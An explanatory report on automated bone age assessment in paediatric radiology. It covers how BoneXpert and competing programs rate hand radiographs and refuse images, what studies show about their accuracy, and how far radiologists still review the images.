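# How radiology divides image reading between people and AI, from AI second reads to results no one checks against the image

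## What does reading a radiograph involve, and at what points can software take over?

Radiology is the medical specialty that uses X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and related techniques to diagnose disease. Radiologists spend most of their working time reading images that other doctors have ordered and reporting what they find. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now do part of that reading. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and Knowable Magazine puts radiology's share at about three-quarters.

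Departments rely on such software to very different degrees. In some, a radiologist reads every image and then consults the software as a second opinion. At the other extreme, the doctor who ordered the scan acts on the software's result and nobody looks at the image. Bone age rating, which estimates a child's skeletal maturity from a hand X-ray, is a useful example for studying the range in between. The Danish company Visiana designed its bone age program BoneXpert, released in 2009, to replace the human rater. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022) reports how radiologists said they use it in practice. Two of the paper's four authors work for Visiana.

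### From request to treatment

An imaging examination begins with a referrer, the clinician who orders it. For a bone age assessment, this is usually a paediatrician or a paediatric endocrinologist (a specialist in children's hormones and growth), according to *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method*, a study of South African children. The referrer examines the child and fills in a request. In Australia, the request must identify the patient, name the examination and be signed and dated, and it should also explain why the patient needs the image, according to the systematic review *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*. A radiographer then takes the radiograph, which goes into the PACS, the hospital system that stores and displays medical images. A radiologist opens it there, reads it with the request in mind and writes a report. The report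 goes back to the referrer, who decides on treatment.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026) explains that UK radiation law divides this chain between a referrer, a practitioner and an operator. The referrer supplies the medical information, the practitioner judges whether the benefit justifies the radiation, and the operator carries out the practical steps. Interpreting the image counts as one of the operator's steps, and the hospital must make sure that somebody records an evaluation of every patient's exposure.

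The person who evaluates the image is normally a radiologist, but not always. University Hospitals Birmingham (2023), an NHS trust, also accepts reports by specially trained radiographers and assessments by the referrer, such as an emergency department doctor. For certain examinations, its staff enter the image in the records system as "auto reported", and the referrer is then responsible for the full evaluation. So a hospital can have images that no radiologist reads even when no AI is involved, but a clinician still has a duty to evaluate the exposure.

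Software can be used at almost any stage of a radiologist's work. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) combines two observational studies of how radiologists spend their day and finds that performing and interpreting examinations takes about two-thirds of it. Choosing the imaging protocol takes 5.5 per cent, and much of the rest goes on conversations with colleagues. The paper lists AI applications that, before the scan, check whether the requested test is appropriate and summarise the patient's history. Others sort the work list by urgency, mark suspicious areas, measure organs, draft the report and explain it to the patient. With nearly all of these, a radiologist still looks at the image. The exception is what Langlotz calls study delegation, in which software picks out the examinations that need no human reader.

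### Bone age and how people rate it

Bone age is the age at which half the children in a reference population have reached the skeletal maturity seen on a hand and wrist radiograph. An eight-year-old girl with a bone age of six and a half has hand bones as mature as those of a typical child eighteen months younger. For a short child, a delayed bone age is often good news because it suggests that more growing time remains. Early puberty makes the skeleton mature faster and growth stop early, so a child who is tall at eight may become a short adult. Doctors use bone age to diagnose disorders of growth and puberty, predict adult height and follow treatment. With growth hormone treatment, they care mostly about the change from one radiograph to the next, which inconsistent rating distorts.

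The hand is convenient because it contains many bones that mature in a fairly predictable order. In a young child, the ends of the finger bones, called epiphyses, are separate from the shafts. They widen until they are as wide as the shafts and later fuse with them. A rater judges how far each bone has matured.

Most raters use the Greulich and Pyle method, which compares the radiograph with an atlas of reference images. According to the review *Evaluation of Bone Age in Children*, the atlas is based on radiographs of about 1,000 white children from better-off families in Cleveland, Ohio, taken between 1931 and 1942. It has 31 standard images for boys and 27 for girls. The rater starts with the standard nearest to the child's actual age, compares the radiograph with that image and the neighbouring ones, and chooses the most similar, though often none fits exactly. The rater then goes through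 the hand bone by bone.

The main alternative, Tanner-Whitehouse, replaces the overall comparison with a scoring scheme. The rater assigns each bone a developmental stage, each stage carries a score, and the total converts to a bone age. *SenseCare*, a paper on an imaging software platform, describes a version that uses 20 bones. A common variant leaves out the small wrist bones and uses 13. Tanner-Whitehouse is slower than Greulich and Pyle. In *Bone age assessment* (Tewattanarat, Chaisiwamongkol and colleagues, 2026), six paediatric radiologists and six paediatric endocrinologists in Thailand rated 1,725 hand radiographs by both methods, averaging 1.4 minutes with Greulich and Pyle and 4.6 with the 13-bone Tanner-Whitehouse.

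The same study shows how far competent readers differ. Three readers rated each image, knowing only the child's sex, and two readers using the Greulich and Pyle atlas differed by six and a half months on average. The differences were much larger for some images. For one girl, the three atlas ratings were 8 years 10 months, 10 years and 11 years, while the Tanner-Whitehouse ratings of the same hand were within four months of each other. When readers rated an image again months later, they differed from their own earlier rating by about six months. That figure probably overstates the usual difference, since the readers repeated mainly the images on which they had disagreed. Still, anyone judging whether software has got a bone age wrong has to allow for human ratings that themselves vary by about half a year.

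### Two tasks in one image

The rating is only part of what a radiologist does with a hand radiograph. Thodberg and colleagues distinguish measuring maturity, which is mechanical, slow and tedious to do well, from looking for disease, which an experienced radiologist does quickly. The radiologist looks, for example, for signs of a skeletal dysplasia (an inherited disorder of bone growth) or Turner syndrome (a chromosomal condition that makes girls short).

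Measuring bone age and searching for disease also require different information. A rater who knows the child's age may shift the bone age estimate towards it, so it can help not to know the context. A radiologist searching for disease needs the context, because a slightly odd bone means more in a child with a suggestive history, and also draws on experience of other parts of the skeleton. Software can be trained to measure bone age with a large set of rated hand radiographs, but training it to recognise individual dysplasias would take many examples of each, which Thodberg and colleagues doubt anyone could easily collect.

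Bone-age programs do only the measurement part of reading a hand radiograph, so the bone age can be correct even when a diagnosis has been missed.

### Measuring accuracy

The search for disease has a yes-or-no answer, and two figures measure a reader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader identifies. If 20 of 1,000 hand radiographs show a sign of disease and the reader finds 18, sensitivity is 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the reader calls clear. If the reader clears 931 of the remaining 980, specificity is 95 per cent.

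Those sound like similar performances, but the same reader has raised 49 false alarms to find 18 real cases. When a disease is uncommon, even a small error rate among healthy people produces many false alarms. AuntMinnie's news report *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* gives real figures for a model that screened 97,651 studies for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Its sensitivity was 72.7 per cent and its specificity 99.9 per cent. The model therefore missed more than a quarter of the cases and, at one false alarm per thousand clear studies, raised roughly a hundred false alarms.

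Bone age is a number, so the usual measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between two sets of ratings. It gives the typical size of the difference, with large differences weighted more. If the software differs from the reference rating by 0.6 years in each of four children, the RMSE is 0.6 years. The RMSE is also 0.6 years if the software is exactly right for three of the children and wrong by 1.2 years for the fourth. A department that sees only the RMSE in a brochure therefore cannot tell whether the software makes small errors in every child or a large error in a few.

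Thodberg and colleagues report that the 2019 version of BoneXpert had an RMSE of 0.63 years against a single human rater and 0.45 years against the average of six. The average is the fairer test of the software because a single rater's errors add to the RMSE, and averaging six raters removes much of that error.

### Five levels of reliance

Software can take over the measurement, the decision about which images a person sees, or both. The table lists these possibilities from least to most reliance on software, in an order devised for this report.

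| Level | Who views the image, and in what order | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| AI second read | A radiologist reads it unaided first, then compares the result with the software's | The radiologist, for the bone age and the search for disease |
| AI-assisted reading | A radiologist reads it with the software's output already in view | The radiologist, for both |
| AI rating with image check | The software supplies the bone age; a radiologist then looks only for signs of disease | The radiologist, for a report whose number comes from the software |
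| Exception-only reading | The software goes first; a radiologist views only the images that it rejects or does not classify as normal | The radiologist for those images, nobody for the rest |
| Referrer acts on AI output | The result goes straight to the referrer; no one is required to view the image | Nobody signs a reading; the referrer answers for the treatment |

In an invented case, an eight-year-old girl is short for her age, and her endocrinologist is considering growth hormone. A panel of careful raters would put her bone age at 7 years, but the software puts it at 8 years 6 months, an unusually large error for a program with the accuracy just given. This would make her look slightly advanced when she is really a year behind. Her radiograph also shows that her fourth metacarpal, the bone in the palm behind the ring finger, is short, which can be a sign of Turner syndrome. Both the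 wrong bone age and the short bone need to be caught.

With an AI second read, the radiologist works through the atlas, writes down 7 years and then opens the software's result. The two readings are eighteen months apart, far more than two experts usually differ by, so she goes back to the image and has a good chance of finding the software's error. The comparison would work just as well if the mistake were hers. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that people tend to err through fatigue or distraction and software through unfamiliar cases or missing context, so their mistakes overlap only partly. But if she overlooks the short metacarpal, a possible sign of Turner syndrome, the second read will not catch it, because a bone-age program does not check for the syndrome.

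In AI-assisted reading, she opens the PACS and sees the software's estimate of 8 years 6 months beside the hand. She can still disagree, but a Greulich and Pyle rating starts from one standard image and moves on to the neighbouring ones, and having seen the estimate, she will probably start near eight and a half. This makes automation bias possible, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, over what one would otherwise have seen or concluded. If she signs for 8 years 6 months, nobody can tell afterwards whether she judged the age herself or deferred to the software. She has the same chance as before to notice the metacarpal, unless checking the number has used up her attention.

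In AI rating with image check, the radiologist doesn't use the atlas. She looks over the bones, sees the short metacarpal and recommends a test for Turner syndrome, but the same report includes the wrong bone age. She would notice if the AI rated a toddler's hand at fourteen years, but an error of eighteen months is hard to see at a glance when even experts using the atlas sometimes differ by more than a year. Her signature is slightly awkward because, under the UK guidance, signing means taking responsibility for that specific task, and she has not done the measuring.

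In exception-only reading, a radiologist sees the girl's radiograph only if the software's own filter rejects it. In bone-age software the filter is self-validation, in which the program tests whether the image is within the range it can rate and refuses it if not. If the program refuses her radiograph, a radiologist reads it in full and can find both problems. If the program accepts it, the bone age is reported and no one in the radiology department sees either problem. BoneXpert is quite likely to accept it, because the program can leave out bones that look unusual and still average the others. For images that pass the filter, the program is working as autonomous AI, meaning software that issues a result in place of a human reader, for all examinations or a defined part of them.

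When the referrer acts on AI output, the endocrinologist receives a bone age of 8 years 6 months, and no further step is required. Unlike the radiologist, she knows the girl's growth over the past year, parents' heights, stage of puberty and blood test results. Tewattanarat and colleagues advise reading every bone age against such facts, and an advanced bone age in a slow-growing girl with no sign of puberty might seem odd enough for her to open the image. She could then rate it competently. In their study, endocrinologists and radiologists using Greulich and Pyle differed by only 0.17 months on average, although on single images they could differ by sixteen months in either direction.

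We can't tell from that study whether she would notice the metacarpal, because it excluded radiographs with structural bone abnormalities and children with confirmed syndromes or dysplasias. A chromosome test might still lead to the diagnosis, since doctors often order one when investigating why a girl is short. Although Thodberg and colleagues describe a tool built to replace the rater, they discourage endocrinologists from bypassing the radiologist because they fear missed diagnoses.

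### Assist, replace, extend

The best-known classification of radiology software has three classes and comes from Bram van Ginneken, a professor of medical image analysis at Radboud University in the Netherlands. AI-assist helps the radiologist with a task, AI-replace takes over a task, and AI-extend derives information that a human reader would not routinely extract. *Radiology and radiologists*, Krassnitzer's report on a talk van Ginneken gave in 2018, lists his examples: a workstation that finds and measures nodules on lung CT scans, BoneXpert, and a service that quantifies lung damage to help select patients for a valve treatment.

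These classes describe what a program is for, while the five levels describe what a department does with it, so a program's use can differ from its design. BoneXpert is designed as AI-replace, but a department that uses it for an AI second read or for AI-assisted reading has turned it into AI-assist. AI rating with image check is a hybrid, because the software takes over the measurement and a person does the entire search for disease. Exception-only reading is AI-replace for the images that pass the filter, and "referrer acts on AI output" is AI-replace for all images. AI-extend can be part of any level. For example, BoneXpert also calculates a bone health index from the thickness of the outer bone in three metacarpals, and that figure can accompany the bone age regardless of who looks at the image.

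In an article in HealthManagement (2019), based on a lecture about breast imaging, van Ginneken also describes his own ladder of uses for AI. The lowest rung is software that marks suspicious spots for a second look. The next is software that sorts the work list, or that serves as one of the two readers in screening programmes where two people normally read each mammogram. The rung above that is examinations that nobody looks at, and the top rung is autonomous AI. The radiologist remains responsible on the lower rungs, but van Ginneken warns that higher up the computer itself could cause something critical to be missed.

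Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research propose another way to divide the work. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they would have AI prepare the case before the radiologist interprets it, have the radiologist go first and AI draft the report afterwards, or assign each case entirely to one or the other. The last option is close to exception-only reading. Rajpurkar and Topol argue for separate roles because radiologists who work with AI output do not know when to trust it and when to trust themselves. This objection applies specifically to AI-assisted reading.

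### Van Ginneken and Langlotz

How far up these ladders radiology should go is disputed. Van Ginneken argues for replacement, starting with single tasks. If an expert can answer a question by looking at an image for a second, or scrolling through a scan for a few seconds, he argues that deep learning (the training of layered neural networks directly on images) can match or beat the expert, given a large, well-labelled data set and the necessary engineering. He then asks why a radiologist should be involved at all, and why the treating doctor should not use the automated result directly. As a precedent, he cites optical coherence tomography, a retinal imaging technique that ophthalmologists developed and whose images they have always read themselves. He also points to countries with few radiologists, where software he helped develop already screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

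He cited bone age as proof that replacement was happening, and said in 2018 that half of radiologists no longer looked at the images. That figure was too high, at least for the users who answered a later survey by Thodberg and colleagues, where 17 per cent said they no longer looked. He is more cautious about timing than the "painful divorce" in his talk's title suggests. In 2019 he expected five years of gentle introduction, thought that society would not forgive a really terrible error by a machine, and considered full autonomy more a legal question than a technical one.

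In *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019), Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz predicts that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." He points to a catalogue of nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations. Studies comparing software with radiologists test one disease or a handful, while radiologists also have to recognise the rare conditions in what he calls "the long tail". He compares AI to an autopilot, which handles repetitive work but leaves a trained pilot able to look out of the window when a sensor fails. He also cites the arrival of MRI, which needed careful configuration and specialists who could tell a real finding from an artefact, although some people had expected its clear pictures to let family doctors manage without radiologists.

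Langlotz more recently illustrated the argument with numbers in Knowable Magazine. If software detected 95 per cent of lung nodules and radiologists detected 90, he says, replacing the radiologists would still be a mistake, because they would find some of the 5 per cent that the software missed. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that radiologists working with the software still find what they would have found alone, and the example cannot establish that. His 2019 article includes a reason for caution. American radiologists bought computer-aided detection for mammograms in large numbers, and it had no appreciable effect on their accuracy.

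Both men have a commercial stake in the field. Van Ginneken founded an image-analysis company, and Langlotz has declared stock options in several AI firms and research contracts with scanner manufacturers.

Langlotz, who made the cockpit comparison, assumes in his 2025 workforce model that within five years AI could take 40 per cent of radiographs and 50 per cent of mammograms off the radiologist's list without human review. Together with other applications, mainly report drafting, this would cut radiologists' working hours by 33 per cent, with a range of 14 to 49. Many of the inputs are his own estimates, and he expects considerable resistance to delegating reads to AI. He does not expect job losses, because the number of scans keeps growing.

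Langlotz argues for delegating chest X-rays that software has classified as almost certainly normal. His argument does not carry over to bone age, because a bone-age program does not check whether a hand is normal. It accepts a radiograph when it finds enough bones that it can rate, and a hand with clearly visible disease can pass that test. The case for leaving bone-age images unread therefore has to rest on how often such hands turn up and on what makes the program reject a radiograph.

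## How does automated bone-age software reach a rating, and when does it refuse?

BoneXpert rates a hand one bone at a time and refuses an image mainly when too few bones give a usable answer. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest description of the current generation, version 3. It also reports the most favourable figures, and one of its five authors, Hans Henrik Thodberg, works for Visiana, so it matters whether outsiders get the same results.

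### From the image to a number

The program first tries to outline 28 bones: the seven small bones of the wrist (carpals) and 21 tubular bones (the radius and ulna in the forearm and the 19 bones of the palm and fingers). It then reduces each bone's shape, brightness and texture to a set of scores, and a model turns those scores into a bone age for that bone. Visiana used conventional machine learning for this rather than deep learning, and developed version 3 on 30,031 radiographs from seven sites. Boys and girls have separate models, except below a bone age of two.

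Each of the 21 models estimates the maturity of the whole hand from a single bone, so the program can still give a sensible answer without several of the bones. The carpals do not count towards the main result. Martin and colleagues point out that these bones mature under different hormonal control and respond less to sex hormones. For younger children, the program prints a separate carpal age.

Before it averages anything, the program applies two tests to each tubular bone. It drops a bone whose shape or density is too unlike the training images. It also drops a bone whose age is too far from the average of all the tubular bones. Above a bone age of 7 years, "too far" means more than 2.4 years. Below 7, the limit falls in a straight line to 1.2 years at birth:

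limit = 1.2 + 1.2 × (bone age ÷ 7)

At 3.5 years the limit is therefore 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 years. If a hand averages 3.5 years, a finger bone rated at 5.2 years counts, but one rated at 5.4 does not. The formula uses bone age, so a five-year-old with a bone age of 3.5 years gets the same limit.

The final bone age is the average of the ages of the remaining bones. In a full set of 21, an error of two years in one bone changes the average by only about five weeks. But the outlier test can't detect an error that shifts every bone in the same direction, such as a wrong entry for the child's sex, because no bone then stands out.

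### When it refuses

The program refuses the whole image under four conditions. The main one is that fewer than eight of the 21 tubular bones pass both tests. Martin and colleagues describe eight as a compromise between safety and efficiency, and think any number from five to eleven would also have merit.

Two more conditions concern sharpness, which the program measures at the edges of the three middle metacarpals. Radiographs on film score between 5 and 6.5. The program refuses images that score above 13 as too sharp and those below 4 as too blurred. Modern X-ray systems often sharpen images automatically, and Visiana's *BoneXpert Online* (2021), the instructions for the browser version, warns that too much sharpening can skew the bone age. The last condition applies to nearly mature hands. Once the short bones pass a bone age of 17 years in boys or 15 in girls, only the radius still shows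 change, so the program refuses the image if it cannot rate the radius. Researchers can switch off these three conditions, but clinics cannot.

A refusal does not always come with a clear reason. According to Visiana's instructions, the same message can mean that the bones are abnormal, the hand was badly placed, the image is poor or the image was processed too heavily. Someone has to look at the radiograph to tell whether the child needs a second X-ray or a diagnosis.

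Martin and colleagues report that the program rejected 0.4 per cent of 14,036 images that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published for a bone-age competition in 2017. That figure counts only the 59 images with too few usable bones. The program also flagged 80 images as too sharp and four as lacking a usable radius, which brings the total to 143, or 1 per cent.

Thodberg and colleagues mention a refusal rate of about 3 per cent, which they find acceptable. This figure comes from their own clinical practice, since their survey did not ask other users about refusals. Two studies with no Visiana author both found a rate in between, 2.3 per cent. *A critical comparative study of the performance of three AI-assisted programs* (Pape, Rosolowski and colleagues, 2024) recorded seven refusals among 306 hands at Leipzig University Hospital, and *Comparison of bone age assessment using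 manual Greulich and Pyle method* recorded six among 260 in Johannesburg. A department that rates 300 hands a year would have about one refusal at 0.4 per cent and nine at 3 per cent.

Part of the gap comes from differences in counting, and a department can close another part. Of the six images the software refused in Johannesburg, two showed too few bones (one showed only the wrist), two had an object lying over the hand, and two showed fingers the child could not straighten.

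The images that barely pass are more informative about the filter than the ones it refuses. The program kept at least 19 of the 21 bones in 96.3 per cent of the RSNA images, well above the minimum. But 29 images passed with only eight to ten bones, and Martin and colleagues show four of these. In one, a girl's index finger and its metacarpal are missing, probably because a surgeon moved the finger to replace an absent thumb. The program kept ten bones and gave an age. In another, it kept nine bones of a hand that, according to the paper, needs further evaluation for a genetic disorder. Martin and colleagues argue that so many dropped bones will alert the radiologist, but that works only if a radiologist opens the annotated image.

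Visiana's instructions go further and state that any bone age the program gives "can always be considered safe". On this view, using the program in children with altered bones is inefficient but not risky. That could be true at most of the bone-age number itself, and the Johannesburg results below cast doubt on even that.

### What comes back

The program returns a copy of the radiograph to the PACS, with each bone outlined and labelled with its own age. A few lines of text give the overall result. Thodberg and colleagues print an example for a girl of 7.6 years:

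- "BA (GP): 7.38 y (F)" is the bone age on the Greulich and Pyle scale, averaged over the tubular bones. F means female. The program does not work out the sex from the hand but takes it from the header, the patient and examination data stored in the image file.
- The standard deviation score, −0.07, compares her with other girls of her age. Among healthy children over seven, one standard deviation of bone age is about a year, so she is roughly a month behind.
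- The calendar age, 7.60 years, comes from the birth date and examination date in the header.
- The carpal bone age is the average of the seven wrist bones.
- "BA (TW3)" is the bone age by the third version of the Tanner-Whitehouse method.
- The bone health index has a standard deviation score of its own, which compares her with girls of the same bone age.

In the first three lines, the girl's bone age is 0.22 years below her calendar age, but her score puts her only about a month behind her peers. This is probably because girls in the comparison group also average slightly below their calendar age on the atlas at this age.

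### How large is the error?

Martin and colleagues define the true bone age of a hand as the average rating that a very large number of experts would give it using the atlas. Nobody has such an average, and the closest substitute is a separate RSNA test set of 200 images with six independent ratings each. BoneXpert's RMSE of 0.45 years, given earlier, is its error relative to the average of those six ratings.

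Part of that 0.45 belongs to the raters. Estimates of how far single raters scatter around the true value run from 0.52 to 0.68 years in Martin and colleagues' data, so take 0.6 as a round figure. Averaging six raters reduces the scatter to 0.6 ÷ √6, about 0.24 years, but doesn't remove it. If the raters' errors and the software's are independent, their squares add up, and the software's own error is what remains after subtraction:

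√(0.45² − 0.6²/6) = √(0.2025 − 0.06) ≈ 0.38 years

With a scatter of 0.68, the value measured on these images, the answer is 0.35. The paper prints 0.33 because it gives 0.68 ÷ √6 as 0.31 instead of 0.28.

The same arithmetic shows how much a single rater distorts the comparison. Software with an error of 0.38 years, compared with one rater whose scatter is 0.6, will show an RMSE of √(0.38² + 0.6²), or 0.71. Halving the software's error would only bring that down to 0.63, and perfect software would still show 0.6. In Tübingen, where each image had one routine rating, version 3 had an RMSE of 0.62 years and its predecessor 0.72. The true improvement was probably larger than those figures make it look. (The 0.52 for the Tübingen raters is not a direct measurement either. Martin and colleagues obtained it by subtracting the software's estimated error from the 0.62.)

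I would not put much weight on the second decimal of any of this.

The subtraction assumes independent errors, but raters who learned from the same atlas may err in the same direction. Nearly half of BoneXpert's development images also came from the same RSNA competition as the test set. In Leipzig, Pape and colleagues compared the software with the average of three experts and found an RMSE of 0.62 years. Those experts' ratings scattered by 0.62 years, so the same subtraction puts the software's own error at about 0.5 years, clearly more than 0.35. Very young and nearly adult hands do not explain the difference, because the RMSE was slightly higher, at 0.66 years, in the ages that make up 90 per cent of requests.

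The Leipzig team tested version 3.2.2, which still appears to be current. The Royal College of Radiologists' *BoneXpert* entry listed it in November 2023, and the latest Leipzig comparison, from August 2026, used it too.

### Large errors

To find the rare large errors that an RMSE can hide, Martin and colleagues went back to 8,250 Tübingen radiographs of children with short stature, early puberty or congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited hormone disorder that can speed up maturation. They selected the 121 accepted images on which BoneXpert and the original rater differed by more than 1.8 years. Three of the researchers then rated these images again without seeing the earlier ratings or the child's age. The original rating differed from their average by more than 1.5 years in 72 cases, and BoneXpert's rating did so in six.

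This is good evidence that one routine reading produces more gross errors than the program does. The twelvefold ratio is less certain, because the search could not detect images that the rater and the program both got wrong, and the program had been trained on these same radiographs. However, cross-validation (testing a model on images left out of its training) raised the RMSE only from 0.61 to 0.62 years.

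The Johannesburg study found the reverse. BoneXpert differed from the average of three readers by more than 1.5 years in 31 images, which a fourth reader then rated afresh. The new rating was closer to the three-reader average in 23 cases and closer to BoneXpert in eight. By a count from the published table, BoneXpert differed from the fourth reader by more than 1.5 years in 18 images, and the three-reader average did so in four. Those 18 images were about 7 per cent of the ones BoneXpert had accepted. The Tübingen figure was below 0.1 per cent.

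An average of three readers is a much harder standard to match than one routine rating, and the fourth reader was a single person who could also be wrong. The team also used JPEG copies of the images, a format that Visiana supports only for research. But the wrist may be the main reason for the disagreement. For one boy, BoneXpert gave 10.6 years, the three readers averaged 7.7 and the fourth reader gave 7.5, while the program's own carpal age was 7.8. In 20 of the 24 disputed cases with a carpal age, that age was closer than the main result to the three readers' average. The study concludes that human readers give the carpals a lot of weight, and it recommends a bone age that counts carpals and tubular bones equally. The dispute is therefore partly over what bone age should measure, but knowing this does little to help a referrer who receives a result about three years above the human ratings.

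### Products that use deep learning

BoneXpert's main competitors process the whole hand in one step and give no separate age for each bone. Martin and colleagues object that nobody can trace such a result back to the bones. The products differ little in accuracy. Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment*, ran five programs on the same 306 Leipzig radiographs. The RMSE figures in the table cover only the most common ages, about 5 to 15 for girls and 5 to 17 for boys.

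| Program | Images rated, of 306 | RMSE in years, boys / girls | What it turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneXpert | 299 | 0.71 / 0.60 | Images that fail self-validation |
| BoneView (Gleamer) | 244 | 0.73 / 0.63 | Children under 3; no exact age from 17 up |
| PANDA (ImageBiopsy Lab) | 306 | 0.68 / 0.62 | Nothing; warns if the child's age is outside its range |
| TechCare Kids (Milvue) | 305 | 0.69 / 0.58 | One image, reason not given |
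| Deeplasia | 306 | 0.64 / 0.58 | Nothing in this sample |

The differences in average error within these ages were not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out slight ones. Deeplasia, which is not approved as a medical device in Europe or the United States, did best over the full age range. Roland Pfäffle, one of the three experts behind the reference ratings, also co-wrote the paper introducing Deeplasia, so the study was not entirely external.

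The products differ much more in which images they refuse. BoneView rejected a fifth of the sample because of age, with 35 children under three and 27 with a bone age of 17 or more. That rule doesn't exclude a poor image of a ten-year-old's hand. PANDA rated every image. According to the 2024 comparison by Pape and colleagues, it will in principle even give a bone age for a chest X-ray, so the user is responsible for sending the right image. A department that wants to stop viewing images would have to add its own check before relying on such a program. A developer could also screen images before they reach the network, so the lack of a check isn't an inherent limitation of deep learning.

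Less is known about VUNO Med-BoneAge, a South Korean product, because its maker did not reply when the Leipzig team asked to include it. Thodberg and colleagues write that neither VUNO nor PANDA has an image check as sophisticated as BoneXpert's, but this is a competitor's judgement. *A comparison of two artificial intelligence-based methods for assessing bone age* (2025) found almost perfect agreement with two radiologists for both VUNO and BoneXpert in 292 children in Istanbul. But the team had first removed poor images and children with known disorders, and had selected children whose bone age matched their calendar age. These hands are the easiest to rate and would trigger almost no refusals. The agreement statistic, the intraclass correlation, also makes any method look more accurate when ages run from 1 to 15, because a one-year error is small relative to a 14-year range. For example,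 the Johannesburg study reports a correlation of 0.982 for BoneXpert despite 31 disputed images.

*Beyond chronological age* (Schön, Meißner and colleagues, 2026), a study done without Gleamer's involvement, compared the company's program with the original radiology reports of 1,516 unselected children in Dresden. The program's and radiologists' ratings differed by an average of 6.4 months, compared with 5.9 and 4.9 months in two earlier studies of the same program. The two ratings were within six months of each other in 60 per cent of cases. Agreement varied by disease. The average difference was 4.1 months in orthopaedic patients and 6.7 months in children with cancer, and only 14 of 37 children with congenital adrenal hyperplasia had two ratings within six months of each other. Each report came from one radiologist who knew the child's age and diagnosis, so the study can't show whether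 the program or the radiologist was wrong when they differed.

### Other populations

A program can fail in a new population because its ratings differ from those of local experts, or because the atlas itself fits the children badly. BoneXpert's ratings mostly agree well with experts' ratings, but the agreement varies. In the Los Angeles images that Martin and colleagues used, the RMSE was about 0.5 years for white, Hispanic and Asian girls and 0.75 for African American girls, a significant difference that the paper doesn't explain. In Johannesburg, BoneXpert's ratings were 0.43 years higher than the readers' on average. An earlier study listed in the Johannesburg paper found an RMSE of only 0.39 years in healthy Indian children. In 1,285 Czech children, version 3 was closer to Greulich and Pyle raters than version 2 for girls (0.52 against 0.59 years) but further away for boys (0.68 against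 0.55).

Better software cannot fix a poor fit between the atlas and the children. *Acceleration of skeletal maturation in Central Europe over the last two decades* applied BoneXpert and PANDA to 1,331 healthy children. The two programs differed from each other by an average of 0.14 years in boys and 0.20 in girls, but bone age differed from calendar age by more than 0.9 years. Pape and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,653 children who had come to hospital with hand injuries, where the programs put adolescent girls about 11 months ahead of their calendar age and boys about five. A healthy 13-year-old girl in Leipzig can therefore get a bone age of nearly 14 even though the software has rated her correctly by the atlas's standards.

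## How do radiology departments use the bone-age tool in practice?

Most radiologists who have BoneXpert let it supply the bone age but still open the image themselves. The main evidence is a user survey by Thodberg and colleagues, who emailed a questionnaire to 282 radiologists at 149 departments and clinics in the European Union, the UK, Norway, Iceland and Switzerland in June 2020 and again in October 2021. The analysis covers the 97 radiologists (34 per cent) who answered all eight questions. Their 80 departments, in 18 countries, each used the program on between 20 and 3,500 hand X-rays a year, with a median of 300.

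The survey went only to active users of BoneXpert in departments that had already bought it, and half of the paper's authors work for its maker. So it isn't surprising that 99 per cent would recommend the program to another radiologist, and the survey cannot show what happened in departments that tried it and gave it up. The survey is more useful for learning what satisfied customers do with the image after the software has rated it.

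### Time per hand

The questionnaire asked how long the radiologist spent on each bone age before and after installation.

| Time per bone age | Before BoneXpert | With BoneXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No time | 5% | 17% |
| Less than 2 minutes | 9% | 62% |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 49% | 20% |
| More than 5 minutes | 37% | 1% |

Of the 97 respondents, 83 recalled needing more than two minutes before installation, and 20 recalled needing that long afterwards. These figures rely on memory and broad time ranges, so studies that timed the readers give better estimates of the time saved. Still, poor memory is unlikely to explain a change this large.

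In the top row, "no time" combines two different answers. In the questionnaire, *The role of AI in radiology*, it meant that someone else did the rating before installation, but "I no longer look at the image" afterwards. Thodberg and colleagues plot the two as one category that rose from 5 to 17 per cent. The later question also had no option for a radiologist whose colleague handles bone ages, so a few of the 17 who ticked "no time" may work in departments where somebody else still looks at the image.

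### Handing over the rating and dropping the image

The third question asked whether the radiologist would let BoneXpert take over bone age rating completely. A third of respondents (32 people) answered yes, and that this was how they used it today. The others gave reasons for not doing so, and they could tick several:

- 60 per cent needed to look for signs of abnormality, such as a skeletal dysplasia or Turner syndrome.
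- 14 per cent wanted to make sure that the bone age was correct.
- 13 per cent believed that the law required a radiologist to see every image.
- 2 per cent cited payment rules, and 3 per cent gave some other answer.

Only 17 people had stopped looking at the image, so at least 15 of the 32 who had handed the rating over to the tool were still opening the radiograph. They could do both because the question was only about rating bone age, not looking for disease.

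The most common reason for answering "no" was the need to look for abnormalities, which radiologists can do while leaving the bone age to the software. A radiologist who never changes the bone age but always checks for Turner syndrome could truthfully have ticked "yes", "no, I need to look for abnormalities", or both. Only 14 respondents said they looked at the image to check the bone age. The 33 per cent figure for "yes" therefore probably understates how many radiologists leave the bone age to the software.

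The wording of the options may also explain some of the gap. The "yes" option describes how "we" use the program, while the option about no longer looking at the images describes what "I" do. A department may have handed its ratings over to the program even though one of its radiologists still opens the images.

### How often radiologists override the number

Forty per cent of respondents said they never override BoneXpert's bone age, and 43 per cent said they do so in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Another 5 per cent override it in 5 to 25 per cent of cases, and 4 per cent do so more often. The remaining 8 per cent did not know or could not answer.

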